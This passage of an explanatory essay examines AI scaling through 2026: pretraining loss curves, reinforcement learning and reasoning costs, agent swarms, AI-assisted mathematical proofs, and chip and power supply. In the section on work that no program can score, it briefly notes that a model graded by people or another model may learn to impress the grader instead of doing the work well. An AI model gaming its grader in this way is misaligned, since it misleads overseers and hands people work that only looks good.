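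OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to OpenAI's launch figures, the model correctly answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time. It also scored 37% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with GPT-4o's 9%. But o3-mini, a much smaller model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, scored 87% on the same problems. GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and OpenAI stopped offering it to developers that July.

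This was a commercial failure but a reasonable result for pretraining. The bigger model had much more general knowledge, as expected from training on more text. It scored lower than o3-mini on maths because a different kind of training had become a far cheaper way to improve that skill. Few customers would pay 30 times as much for better general knowledge.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5. Post-training was giving the company more for its money, and OpenAI could scale it up sooner on a smaller model. Some people took GPT-5's fairly modest improvement as further proof that scaling had failed, but OpenAI hadn't tried a bigger pretraining run, so the release couldn't show whether one would have been worthwhile.

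By the end of 2025, opinions about pretraining had begun to change. Fortune (2025) reported that Google's researchers credited part of the progress in Gemini 3 Pro to better pretraining, which surprised people who thought companies had little left to gain from it. A month later, OpenAI's vice president for training research, Aidan Clark, said GPT-5.2 had also benefited from improvements in pretraining, but he wouldn't describe them.

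### OpenAI's chart of its own losses

In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses (he calls them *log-perplexity*) of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. AI companies normally keep these numbers secret, but he published them to propose that companies agree on limits to development based partly on this measure. The losses were measured on code from inside OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this code as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of its training data.

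The last column of the table converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token (a geometric mean), assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
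| GPT-6.2 | about 0.76 | 47% |
| An unreleased OpenAI model | about 0.73 | 48% |
| The range OpenAI expects to matter next | 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

The chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception because of its size. The improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and was very large by GPT-6.2. GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5, so OpenAI took more than a year to return to the level of its one big model.

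Clark's remark about GPT-5.2 seems to contradict this, since he credited pretraining with some of the model's improvement even though the loss of OpenAI's models had hardly changed since 2023. Both can be true if OpenAI was using better pretraining to make its models cheaper. It charged developers $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in 2023 and $1.25 for GPT-5 in 2025. Better chips and competition explain part of that drop, but a much smaller model with the same loss would also explain a good deal of it. The flat loss is therefore weak evidence that pretraining had hit a limit, since OpenAI could equally have decided not to build bigger models for a while.

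Pachocki links the steep fall in loss in 2026 to new abilities. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved maths problems for more than a year, and he reports that important results began to appear when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. thezvi accepts this account but questions whether the lower loss caused the change. Almost everything about OpenAI's models was improving at the same time, including their post-training and the time they could spend on a problem. OpenAI could separate these causes by putting an older base model through its newest post-training and giving it the same problems.

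#### Whether the shape of the curve is real

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies the returns to AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little test data.

The clearest way a model could have a higher average loss without being worse is through a change in its *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, roughly doubling the number of different tokens. A larger vocabulary usually packs the same text into fewer tokens, so each one carries more information and is harder to predict. Suppose a piece of code takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and GPT-4 has an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer needs only 950 tokens, a model that predicts the code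 equally well will have an average loss of about 0.96.

If OpenAI didn't correct for the switch, the chart hides some of the progress made after GPT-4 and makes that stretch look flatter than it should. The switch wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 if OpenAI kept the new tokenizer, because all the models on that part of the curve would have used it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing the total by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, which would remove this problem and make it easier to compare companies.

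The age of the test code could also distort the curve by favoring newer models for reasons other than greater intelligence. Programmers adopt new software libraries all the time, and a model can't predict the names of functions that didn't exist when its training data ended. If OpenAI took its snapshot recently, newer models would have an advantage because their training data covers newer software. OpenAI's own models presumably also wrote some of its recent code, and a later model trained in a similar way might predict that code unusually well.

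The main risk is that one company's code isn't representative of the things people want from AI. Pachocki leaves GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because their training data made code a poor guide to their general abilities. Random error from the small sample is less of a concern, because every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually hard file raises all their losses together, and because the fall from about 0.91 to 0.76 is large.

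Microsoft has supplied the only outside check. OpenAI let it test MAI-Base-2 on the same code, and the two companies use the same tokenizer. *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Suleyman published the result, 0.819, the day after Pachocki's post and described it as close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI's models scored well only because they had learned the habits of OpenAI's programmers, a model trained elsewhere shouldn't have scored so close to them. But Microsoft isn't fully independent, since it has a licence to OpenAI's technology, and its result provides no evidence about the part of the curve below 0.82.

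#### How the unknown floor changes the result

Even a perfectly measured curve would be hard to interpret because, as Pachocki acknowledges, nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, meaning the lowest loss a model could reach on it. The floors of 1.69 and 1.82 in the scaling-law papers don't apply, since they were estimated on a different kind of text and OpenAI's models are already far below both.

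How impressive the recent fall is depends heavily on the floor. The next table estimates how much extra compute would have been needed to produce the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 if everything else had stayed the same. It uses the exponents from the 2022 paper, which may not be right for code.

| Assumed floor | Share of reducible loss removed | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 3-fold |
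| 0.30 | 25% | 6-fold |
| 0.50 | 37% | 19-fold |
| 0.65 | 58% | 270-fold |

GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 with a loss close to GPT-4's, so OpenAI made most of this improvement in under a year. If the loss floor is 0.50, the steep fall therefore implies that effective compute grew only somewhat faster than the twelvefold a year that 80,000 Hours estimates. A floor of 0.65 would imply far faster growth in 2026.

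Over the whole period since GPT-4, by contrast, twelvefold growth a year would compound to several thousandfold. None of the floors in the table gives an increase that large, most likely because OpenAI spent much of its extra compute on post-training, on running models for customers and on making base models smaller.

Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as it nears the floor, but each small drop to bring a larger gain in intelligence. He could well be right, because the last predictable structure in a text may be the part that takes real understanding. But his view is hard to test unless researchers first find a way to estimate the floor, because both a steep curve and a flattening one would count as fast progress.

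### Bigger computers or better methods

OpenAI credits the steep fall mostly to research and compute together. How much each contributed matters for forecasting, because a company can buy more compute but can't count on having a new idea by next year. More compute moves models along a scaling curve, while better methods lower the whole curve. If OpenAI published the training compute behind each point on its chart, outsiders could see whether its models had moved along one curve or dropped to a lower one.

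Microsoft has made the boldest public claim about gains from better pretraining methods. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* relays a report that Suleyman told staff in October 2026 that the company's base model was stronger than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute. In November he made the weaker claim that the two were in the same ballpark on OpenAI's test. Under the 2022 formula, quadrupling compute cuts the reducible loss by about 19%, so a fourfold saving would be a substantial gain even if the models are only equal.

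MAI-Base-2 was still trained at large scale, however. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), Microsoft trained it on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for 38 days. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion of them for any one token, a design called *mixture of experts*. The total number of parameters determines how much the model can store, while the number in use determines the compute needed for each token. Hoffmann's formula represents both with a single N, so it can't describe such a model without changes.

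Companies also tend to quote their most flattering number. Suleyman told staff that Microsoft had used 12 times less computation than DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* gives the company's full estimate as 4 to 12 times less than the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Sara Hooker, who used to lead research at the AI company Cohere, argues in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between training compute and performance has become unreliable, and that adding compute is no longer the surest way to make progress. Small models now often beat much larger ones from a year or two before. For example, Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which came out the year before. Hooker credits better data, better post-training and methods that let a small model learn from a large one. She also notes that scaling laws predict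 loss much better than they predict the abilities people care about. Since leaving Cohere, she has co-founded a start-up pursuing an alternative to scaling, so she has a financial stake too.

Her examples are real, but parameter counts exaggerate the savings in compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, training took 7.2 × 10²³ operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Llama has 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute, because Meta compensated for its small size by training it on much more text. A fivefold saving with a better result is still a strong argument for methods, but it doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

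Better methods can make scaling more attractive. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute, for roughly $0.5 million. It then used about ten times as much compute and reports clearly better predictions than any public base model it tested. It estimates that reaching this level with DeepSeek's methods would have cost more than $100 million. These are a company's claims about its own product. If they hold up, they support Hooker's view that methods matter enormously, but they contradict the idea that scaling up no longer helps, because the tenfold increase improved Magic's results further.

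80,000 Hours estimates that, across the industry, compute contributes fourfold growth a year and better methods contribute threefold. By the 2022 formula, the two together would halve the reducible loss in about 1.8 years if developers put all of the gain into pretraining. Compute alone would take 3.3 years and methods alone 4.1, so compute has contributed roughly half of the progress, or slightly more. If spending on bigger computers stopped growing, pretraining would still improve at somewhat less than half its recent speed, as long as researchers kept finding better methods as quickly. They might not, because they need large computers to learn which of their ideas still work in a large model.

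## What reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agents add

OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between 2023 and late 2025, so reinforcement learning and longer reasoning must have produced much of its progress in those years. Part of that gain could happen only once, because reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training compute and could grow much faster than the total only until it made up a large share, as it roughly did by 2026. Progress continued anyway, and in autumn 2026 AI systems helped settle two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The same methods are much less certain to work as well on tasks that no program can score.

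### Why checkable problems lead to longer reasoning

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a developer might have a model write 16 solutions to a maths problem. If four end in the right answer, training makes the model more likely to produce those four and less likely to produce the other twelve.

Nobody shows the model how to reason, but solutions in which it happens to check a step or try a second method are right more often, so training makes these habits more common. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves a ten-step problem about 35% of the time. If it learns to catch and repair half of its mistakes, that rises to about 60%. Checking takes tokens, so the reasoning tends to get longer as it gets better. Longer reasoning also helps directly, because a model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token and can reuse the intermediate results it has written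 down.

OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Ord's essay *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* argues that most of the gains that followed came from using more computation to produce each answer. In the example he analyses, reinforcement learning improved answers somewhat even at the same length, but it helped more by enabling the model to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long. He estimates that this training added only about 1% to the cost of building the model. But reasoning for 30 times as long makes every answer about 30 times as expensive.

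### What each tenfold increase buys

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its score on AIME, a competition for strong American maths students. One showed the score rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other with the compute used for reasoning before each answer. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord works out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each axis covers about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

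Each tenfold increase in inference compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about four, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning by about two. The table applies these rates to a model that starts at 20% accuracy.

| Increase in compute | None | 10× | 100× | 1,000× | 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with more inference compute | 20% | 50% | 80% | – | – |
| Score with more reinforcement learning | 20% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 80% |

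The inference row stops at 100× because OpenAI's chart does, and Ord notes that some benchmarks level off below 80%. The reinforcement learning row has more support. A later OpenAI chart covers four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, from early o1 to o3, and the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% over that range. On average, the odds of a correct answer slightly more than doubled with each tenfold increase.

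Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold therefore helps about as much as tripling the amount of reasoning. Ord finds the same rate when he compares finished models. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match it. On two other benchmarks, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, but this evidence is weaker because Ord has to assume that GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3.

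### The end of the cheap phase

Scaling up reinforcement learning took little extra compute while it was small compared with pretraining. In the next table, pretraining compute stays at 1 and reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold in each row. Each row brings the same improvement in the odds but adds ten times as much compute as the row before.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Growth in the total from the row above |
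|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model had reached the third row. In October, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and 80,000 Hours has since estimated that reinforcement learning uses more than half of training compute. At that share, reinforcement learning compute can't grow much faster than total training compute for long. If the total grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, whereas OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute tenfold between o1 and o3 in well under a year.

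Ord also calculated how much reinforcement learning would have to grow to match a GPT generation, or a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. He cites two estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about a thousandfold increase in inference, or three tenfold steps. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold steps as inference, so it would have to grow a millionfold. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. Scaling that up a millionfold would require replacing every chip with five data centres of 200,000 chips each and using five years of the world's electricity production.

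### How far to trust the millionfold figure

The millionfold figure is much less certain than the argument about the low-compute phase, because a small error in the slopes changes the number of tenfold increases in compute. If reinforcement learning needs 1.5 times as many of these increases as inference, a generation takes about 32,000 times more compute, or 1,000 times more if it needs the same number. With compute growing fourfold a year, those increases would take about seven and a half years and five years respectively, compared with ten years for a millionfold increase. The hundredfold increase in pretraining would take only about 3.3 years.

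Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord estimated his slopes from a few points on charts without numbers. It cites a study in which one training method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The study used far less compute than OpenAI did for o1, so its slopes may not apply at the frontier, but they show how much the choice of method matters. Companies also had little reason to economise when training this way cost them almost nothing. Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning has probably become considerably more efficient since then, largely through better and more varied practice tasks.

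Public research on scaling reinforcement learning is too young for a slope from 2024 to count as a law. A blog review of *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) calls that paper the first serious, structured attempt to work out how to scale this kind of training.

Ord's calculation also leaves out the quality of the base model. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if every attempt fails. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost never solve it in 16 tries, while one that solves it once in 100 attempts will do so about 15% of the time. Better pretraining can therefore allow reinforcement learning to work on problems that were previously too hard. This fits Pachocki's account of OpenAI's mathematical results, which he links to a stronger base model.

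The sparse feedback in reinforcement learning will be a harder disadvantage to remove. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token, but in reinforcement learning it may get a single score for thousands of tokens. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. The problem gets worse as tasks get longer, because an agent may work for days and use an enormous amount of compute before a program scores the result.

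Ord concluded that companies may no longer be able to use more compute to make models more intelligent, only to let them think for longer. That conclusion depended on pretraining having stalled too, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in the following year. His argument that reinforcement learning could be scaled up with little extra compute only temporarily still holds.

### Whether long reasoning stays expensive

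Ord expects longer reasoning to remain expensive because its cost recurs with every answer. Epoch AI accepts much of this. It agrees that more reasoning often improves results more cheaply than more reinforcement learning, at least on tasks the model can already solve with enough reasoning, and that harder tasks often need more steps however good the model is.

But it disagrees that the cost will last, because reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper very quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on the FrontierMath problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would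 cost $500 two years later.

The savings come partly from training small models to imitate a large model's reasoning and partly from training models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Better chips and better software for running the models also help. Epoch AI warns that models trained by imitation seem more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so costs may have fallen less for real work than for benchmarks.

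*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. On the o1 curve, a hundredfold increase in reasoning raises a score from 20% to 80%. If costs fall by a factor of five to ten each year, a company could provide that much extra reasoning at today's price in two to three years. This is somewhat too optimistic, because part of the fall in cost comes from models needing less reasoning for the same result, and the estimate counts that gain twice.

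Prices can also rise for a while. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a shortage of capacity for agents' long tasks could make frontier models more expensive, while everyday users move to smaller ones.

Some of the rising cost isn't a bad sign. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models use more compute partly because they do bigger jobs. A model that writes a 10,000-line program will use far more tokens than one that writes 100 lines, even if it does no more reasoning per line. A person would charge more for the bigger job too, so it makes sense to compare the model's cost with the cost of human work. Redwood Research concludes that most recent progress probably doesn't come from an unsustainable increase in reasoning. This seems a better reading than Ord's for software agents, whose tasks have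 grown from minutes to days. It applies less well to AIME, where the problems stayed the same size and the reasoning grew.

### Thousands of agents at once

A company can also spend inference compute on many agents working in parallel. Naam argues in an October 2026 essay that extra agents can finish many separate jobs sooner, but add little to a system's ability to solve harder problems.

How quickly the returns diminish matters a lot. Doubling the output takes four times as many agents if output grows with the square root of their number, but 1,024 times as many if it grows with the tenth root. With logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output. Naam finds that the clearest experiments with larger teams show logarithmic returns or worse. He contrasts this with models of an intelligence explosion, one of which assumes that twice as many AI researchers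 would write twice as many papers.

Some simple arithmetic suggests why returns might be logarithmic. Suppose agents work independently and the group succeeds if any one of them does.

| Chance that one agent solves the problem | 1 agent | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |
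| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each hundredfold increase in agents makes roughly one more row of problems solvable. If unsolved problems are spread evenly across the first three rows, returns are logarithmic. If many are in the last row, returns flatten sooner, because no number of agents can solve those.

Real groups can do worse than this, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. They can also do better, because an agent that proves a useful intermediate result can pass it to the others. Naam admits that he has less data than he'd like and that the returns may change. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives one reason they might: many early groups relied on elaborate instructions, while later agents will learn teamwork in training. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas reject the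 idea of a single giant mind improving itself and expect large gains from organised groups of agents. All three have posts at Google, and their case rests more on an analogy with evolution than on measurement.

Cursor, which makes a code editor and sells such systems, has had mixed results. *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, by Lin at Cursor, reports that a large group of agents built a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software.

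Even on Naam's view, companies could still run many more agents. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, which is about four tenfold steps up from 10,000. With logarithmic returns, those four steps together would add only about four times what the step from 1,000 to 10,000 agents added.

### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

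OpenAI's most impressive result with a group of agents seems to contradict Naam. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could develop a *singularity*, a point where the speed grows without limit. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it could. About 10,000 agents had found a proof within 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that checks every logical step.

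But OpenAI changed several things at once. It used a new model, which it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and switched to a better-trained version partway through. Its staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after about 100 of them had solved a related problem, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. Naam replies that knowing 10,000 agents ran doesn't tell us what the additional ones contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to compare groups of different sizes using the same model and instructions.

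The agents also had a good starting point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed the basic strategy, which combines an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that blows up. Their version needed an external force with unwanted mathematical properties, and the remaining step was to make that force smooth. OpenAI had also heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The rumour was partly wrong, but it gave OpenAI reason to think the effort might succeed.

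The proof was expensive, though cheap for a problem of this importance. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that it cost several million dollars. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at public GPT-6 Astra prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. In the summer, OpenAI had claimed to have solved ten lesser problems, none of which had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

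On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann Hypothesis, an even more famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version that he already understood, and Claude supplied key steps that he didn't yet fully follow. This is stronger evidence for the model's ability than for the value of large groups of agents.

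The proof is almost certainly correct. It was 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for anyone to check by reading, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several separate programs accepted every step. Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and got the same result (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 25 November, a team from Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed his checks.

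People are still far from understanding the proof. Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long and depends on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians can't yet say whether the proof contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. That matters for Naam's doubt that AI will make conceptual breakthroughs, because a correct proof could rest on a deep new idea or on an immense but fairly conventional search. Mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, AI wasn't the only way to reach the result.

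Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced another Navier–Stokes result on the same day, without any external force. It is stronger than OpenAI's but much less certain. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that the team had not yet released, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it.

Even without that last result, the autumn's mathematical results are strong evidence that AI had not reached a ceiling when reinforcement learning stopped being cheap. They are weaker evidence about which method produced them, since the models had better pretraining, more reinforcement learning and more time to reason.

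### Work that no program can score

Mathematics suits these methods unusually well because a program can check millions of practice answers at almost no cost. When 10,000 agents produce 10,000 proofs, the proof checker Lean can also pick out a correct one, which no program can do for business plans. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will still struggle to plan a wedding when they can solve the hardest problems in mathematics.

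Some habits should carry over from algebra to tasks like planning a wedding. A model that has learned to break a problem into parts and recheck its work can notice that the budget doesn't add up or that the photographer is booked to arrive after the ceremony. But it can't calculate whether the guests will enjoy themselves, and practice at algebra teaches it little about that.

Developers can also train models directly on work that is harder to check by having people or another model grade the answers. Epoch AI reports that much of the effort in reinforcement learning since o1 and o3 has gone into areas beyond maths and coding. This suggests that companies think they can extend the method, but also that skill at maths and coding doesn't automatically carry over to everything else. A model trained this way may learn to impress the grader instead of doing the work well. For example, a persuasive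 business plan may get the same mark as a good one, and it could take years to find out whether a plan was good.

Results from METR and OpenAI are mixed on whether skill at checkable work transfers to other work. Models did far better at rebuilding programs than at designing AI evaluations, as one would expect if it transfers poorly. But OpenAI's agents did better at communication than at building research infrastructure, even though infrastructure work is closer to the coding that companies train them on so heavily.

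This evidence best fits partial transfer, with gains that are large where a model can recognise its own mistakes and smaller where success depends on taste or other people's reactions. If that is right, progress can stay very fast in mathematics and software while other fields advance only as quickly as developers can build good practice tasks for them. Tadepalli's doubt about superintelligence in 2027 concerns those other fields, so a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis does little to answer it.

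## Whether chips, power, data and money can keep growing

According to Epoch AI, the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (plausibly four to six). Chips, power and money can probably support fast growth until about 2028, though perhaps at closer to threefold a year. After that, growth depends on factories and power lines that take years to build, and on AI revenue reaching a noticeable share of the world economy.

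### A forecast from 2024, checked in 2026

In August 2024, the largest known training runs used about 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published that month, examined whether this could keep quadrupling every year, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030. The jump in training compute from GPT-4 to a model of that scale would be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The paper estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow, measuring chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the best AI chip at the time.

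| Limit | Available by 2030 | Largest possible training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training because the computer must process one batch of text and adjust the model's parameters before it starts the next. Developers can use bigger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra text teaches the model little. If a company linked data centres across the United States with an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, each adjustment would take at least 0.11 seconds, leaving time for about 240 million adjustments in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per batch, the model could still train on more than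 10 quadrillion tokens, so the other limits matter much sooner.

The researchers concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably feasible by 2030, and that power would become a constraint first, then chips. They left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars it would take.

So far the industry has kept to this schedule. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the 2 × 10²⁶ that quadrupling from 2024 would have given for 2025. From Grok 4's level, threefold growth a year would reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. Grok 4 was still the largest training run with a public estimate in spring 2026, but most companies don't disclose the size of their runs, so larger ones may well exist.

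Growth may already be slowing towards that threefold rate. In a 2025 conversation, Sevilla and Edelman, Epoch AI's director and its head of data, expected it to fall from fivefold to between 2.5 and 3 times a year, because some of the past growth came from longer training runs. Runs can't keep getting longer, since a company that must finish a model by a certain date often does better to wait for a faster computer. If more chips, better chips and better methods together speed up training ninefold a year, and the company can't upgrade halfway through, the best length for a run is 1/ln 9 of a year, or about five and a half months. Sevilla and Edelman still expected a run of about 10²⁹ operations by 2030. That is half the 2024 figure, a delay of less than a year at their growth rates.

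### Chips

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one company can get a fifth of the world's supply, the world would need about 100 million for that company to do the run. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the total at just over 15 million in January 2026. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the world would reach 100 million in 2028, two years earlier than needed.

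Shipments of AI chips have grown sharply since 2024. That year, Epoch AI expected customers to receive 1.5 to 2 million H100s in total. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

But 2.5-fold growth is much slower than the sixfold growth of 2023. Epoch AI also sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, though this slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

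To make an AI chip, manufacturers have to print the processor's circuits and join the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies this joining step and the memory, rather than the processors, as the bottlenecks of 2025. Memory makers expanded the supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2024 largely by converting production lines for ordinary memory, which leaves less for phones and laptops. AI demand can therefore contribute to a general memory shortage like the one in 2026, and converting more lines makes that shortage worse. Beyond a certain point, memory makers have to build new factories.

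Processors are heading for a similar limit. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that 2 million H100s would take only about 5% of TSMC's yearly capacity on the process used to make them. By October 2026, 80,000 Hours estimated that AI chips used around half of TSMC's most advanced capacity. AI companies could grow quickly by taking capacity that Apple and other phone makers would have used, but going from half the capacity to all of it would only double their supply.

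After that, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. 80,000 Hours reports that ASML at full capacity might support only 20% annual growth in world chip production from 2029. If each chip also becomes 30% more efficient each year, total computing power would grow by about 56% a year, well below the recent rate.

Relying on so few suppliers also creates a risk of a sudden loss of supply, which ordinary growth rates don't reflect. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at 25%. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. Companies could keep using the chips they already had, but new supply might take a couple of years to recover.

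### Sites and electricity

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024, and xAI's Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million in July 2026. Epoch AI's list of planned sites then shows no new record until October 2027, when a Google site is due to reach 2 million. Meta's Hyperion should follow with 3.7 million in January 2028. If the plans hold, the record will grow 3.4-fold in the 18 months from July 2026, doubling about every ten months.

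That is slower, but it would still be enough. If Hyperion ran for five months at 40% of its chips' peak speed, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, more than the roughly 1.3 × 10²⁸ that the quadrupling trend from 2024 requires in 2028. Companies can also train one model at several sites, so training runs could keep growing even when no new record site opens.

Power is harder to predict. To estimate how much a run would need in 2030, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which drew 27 megawatts:

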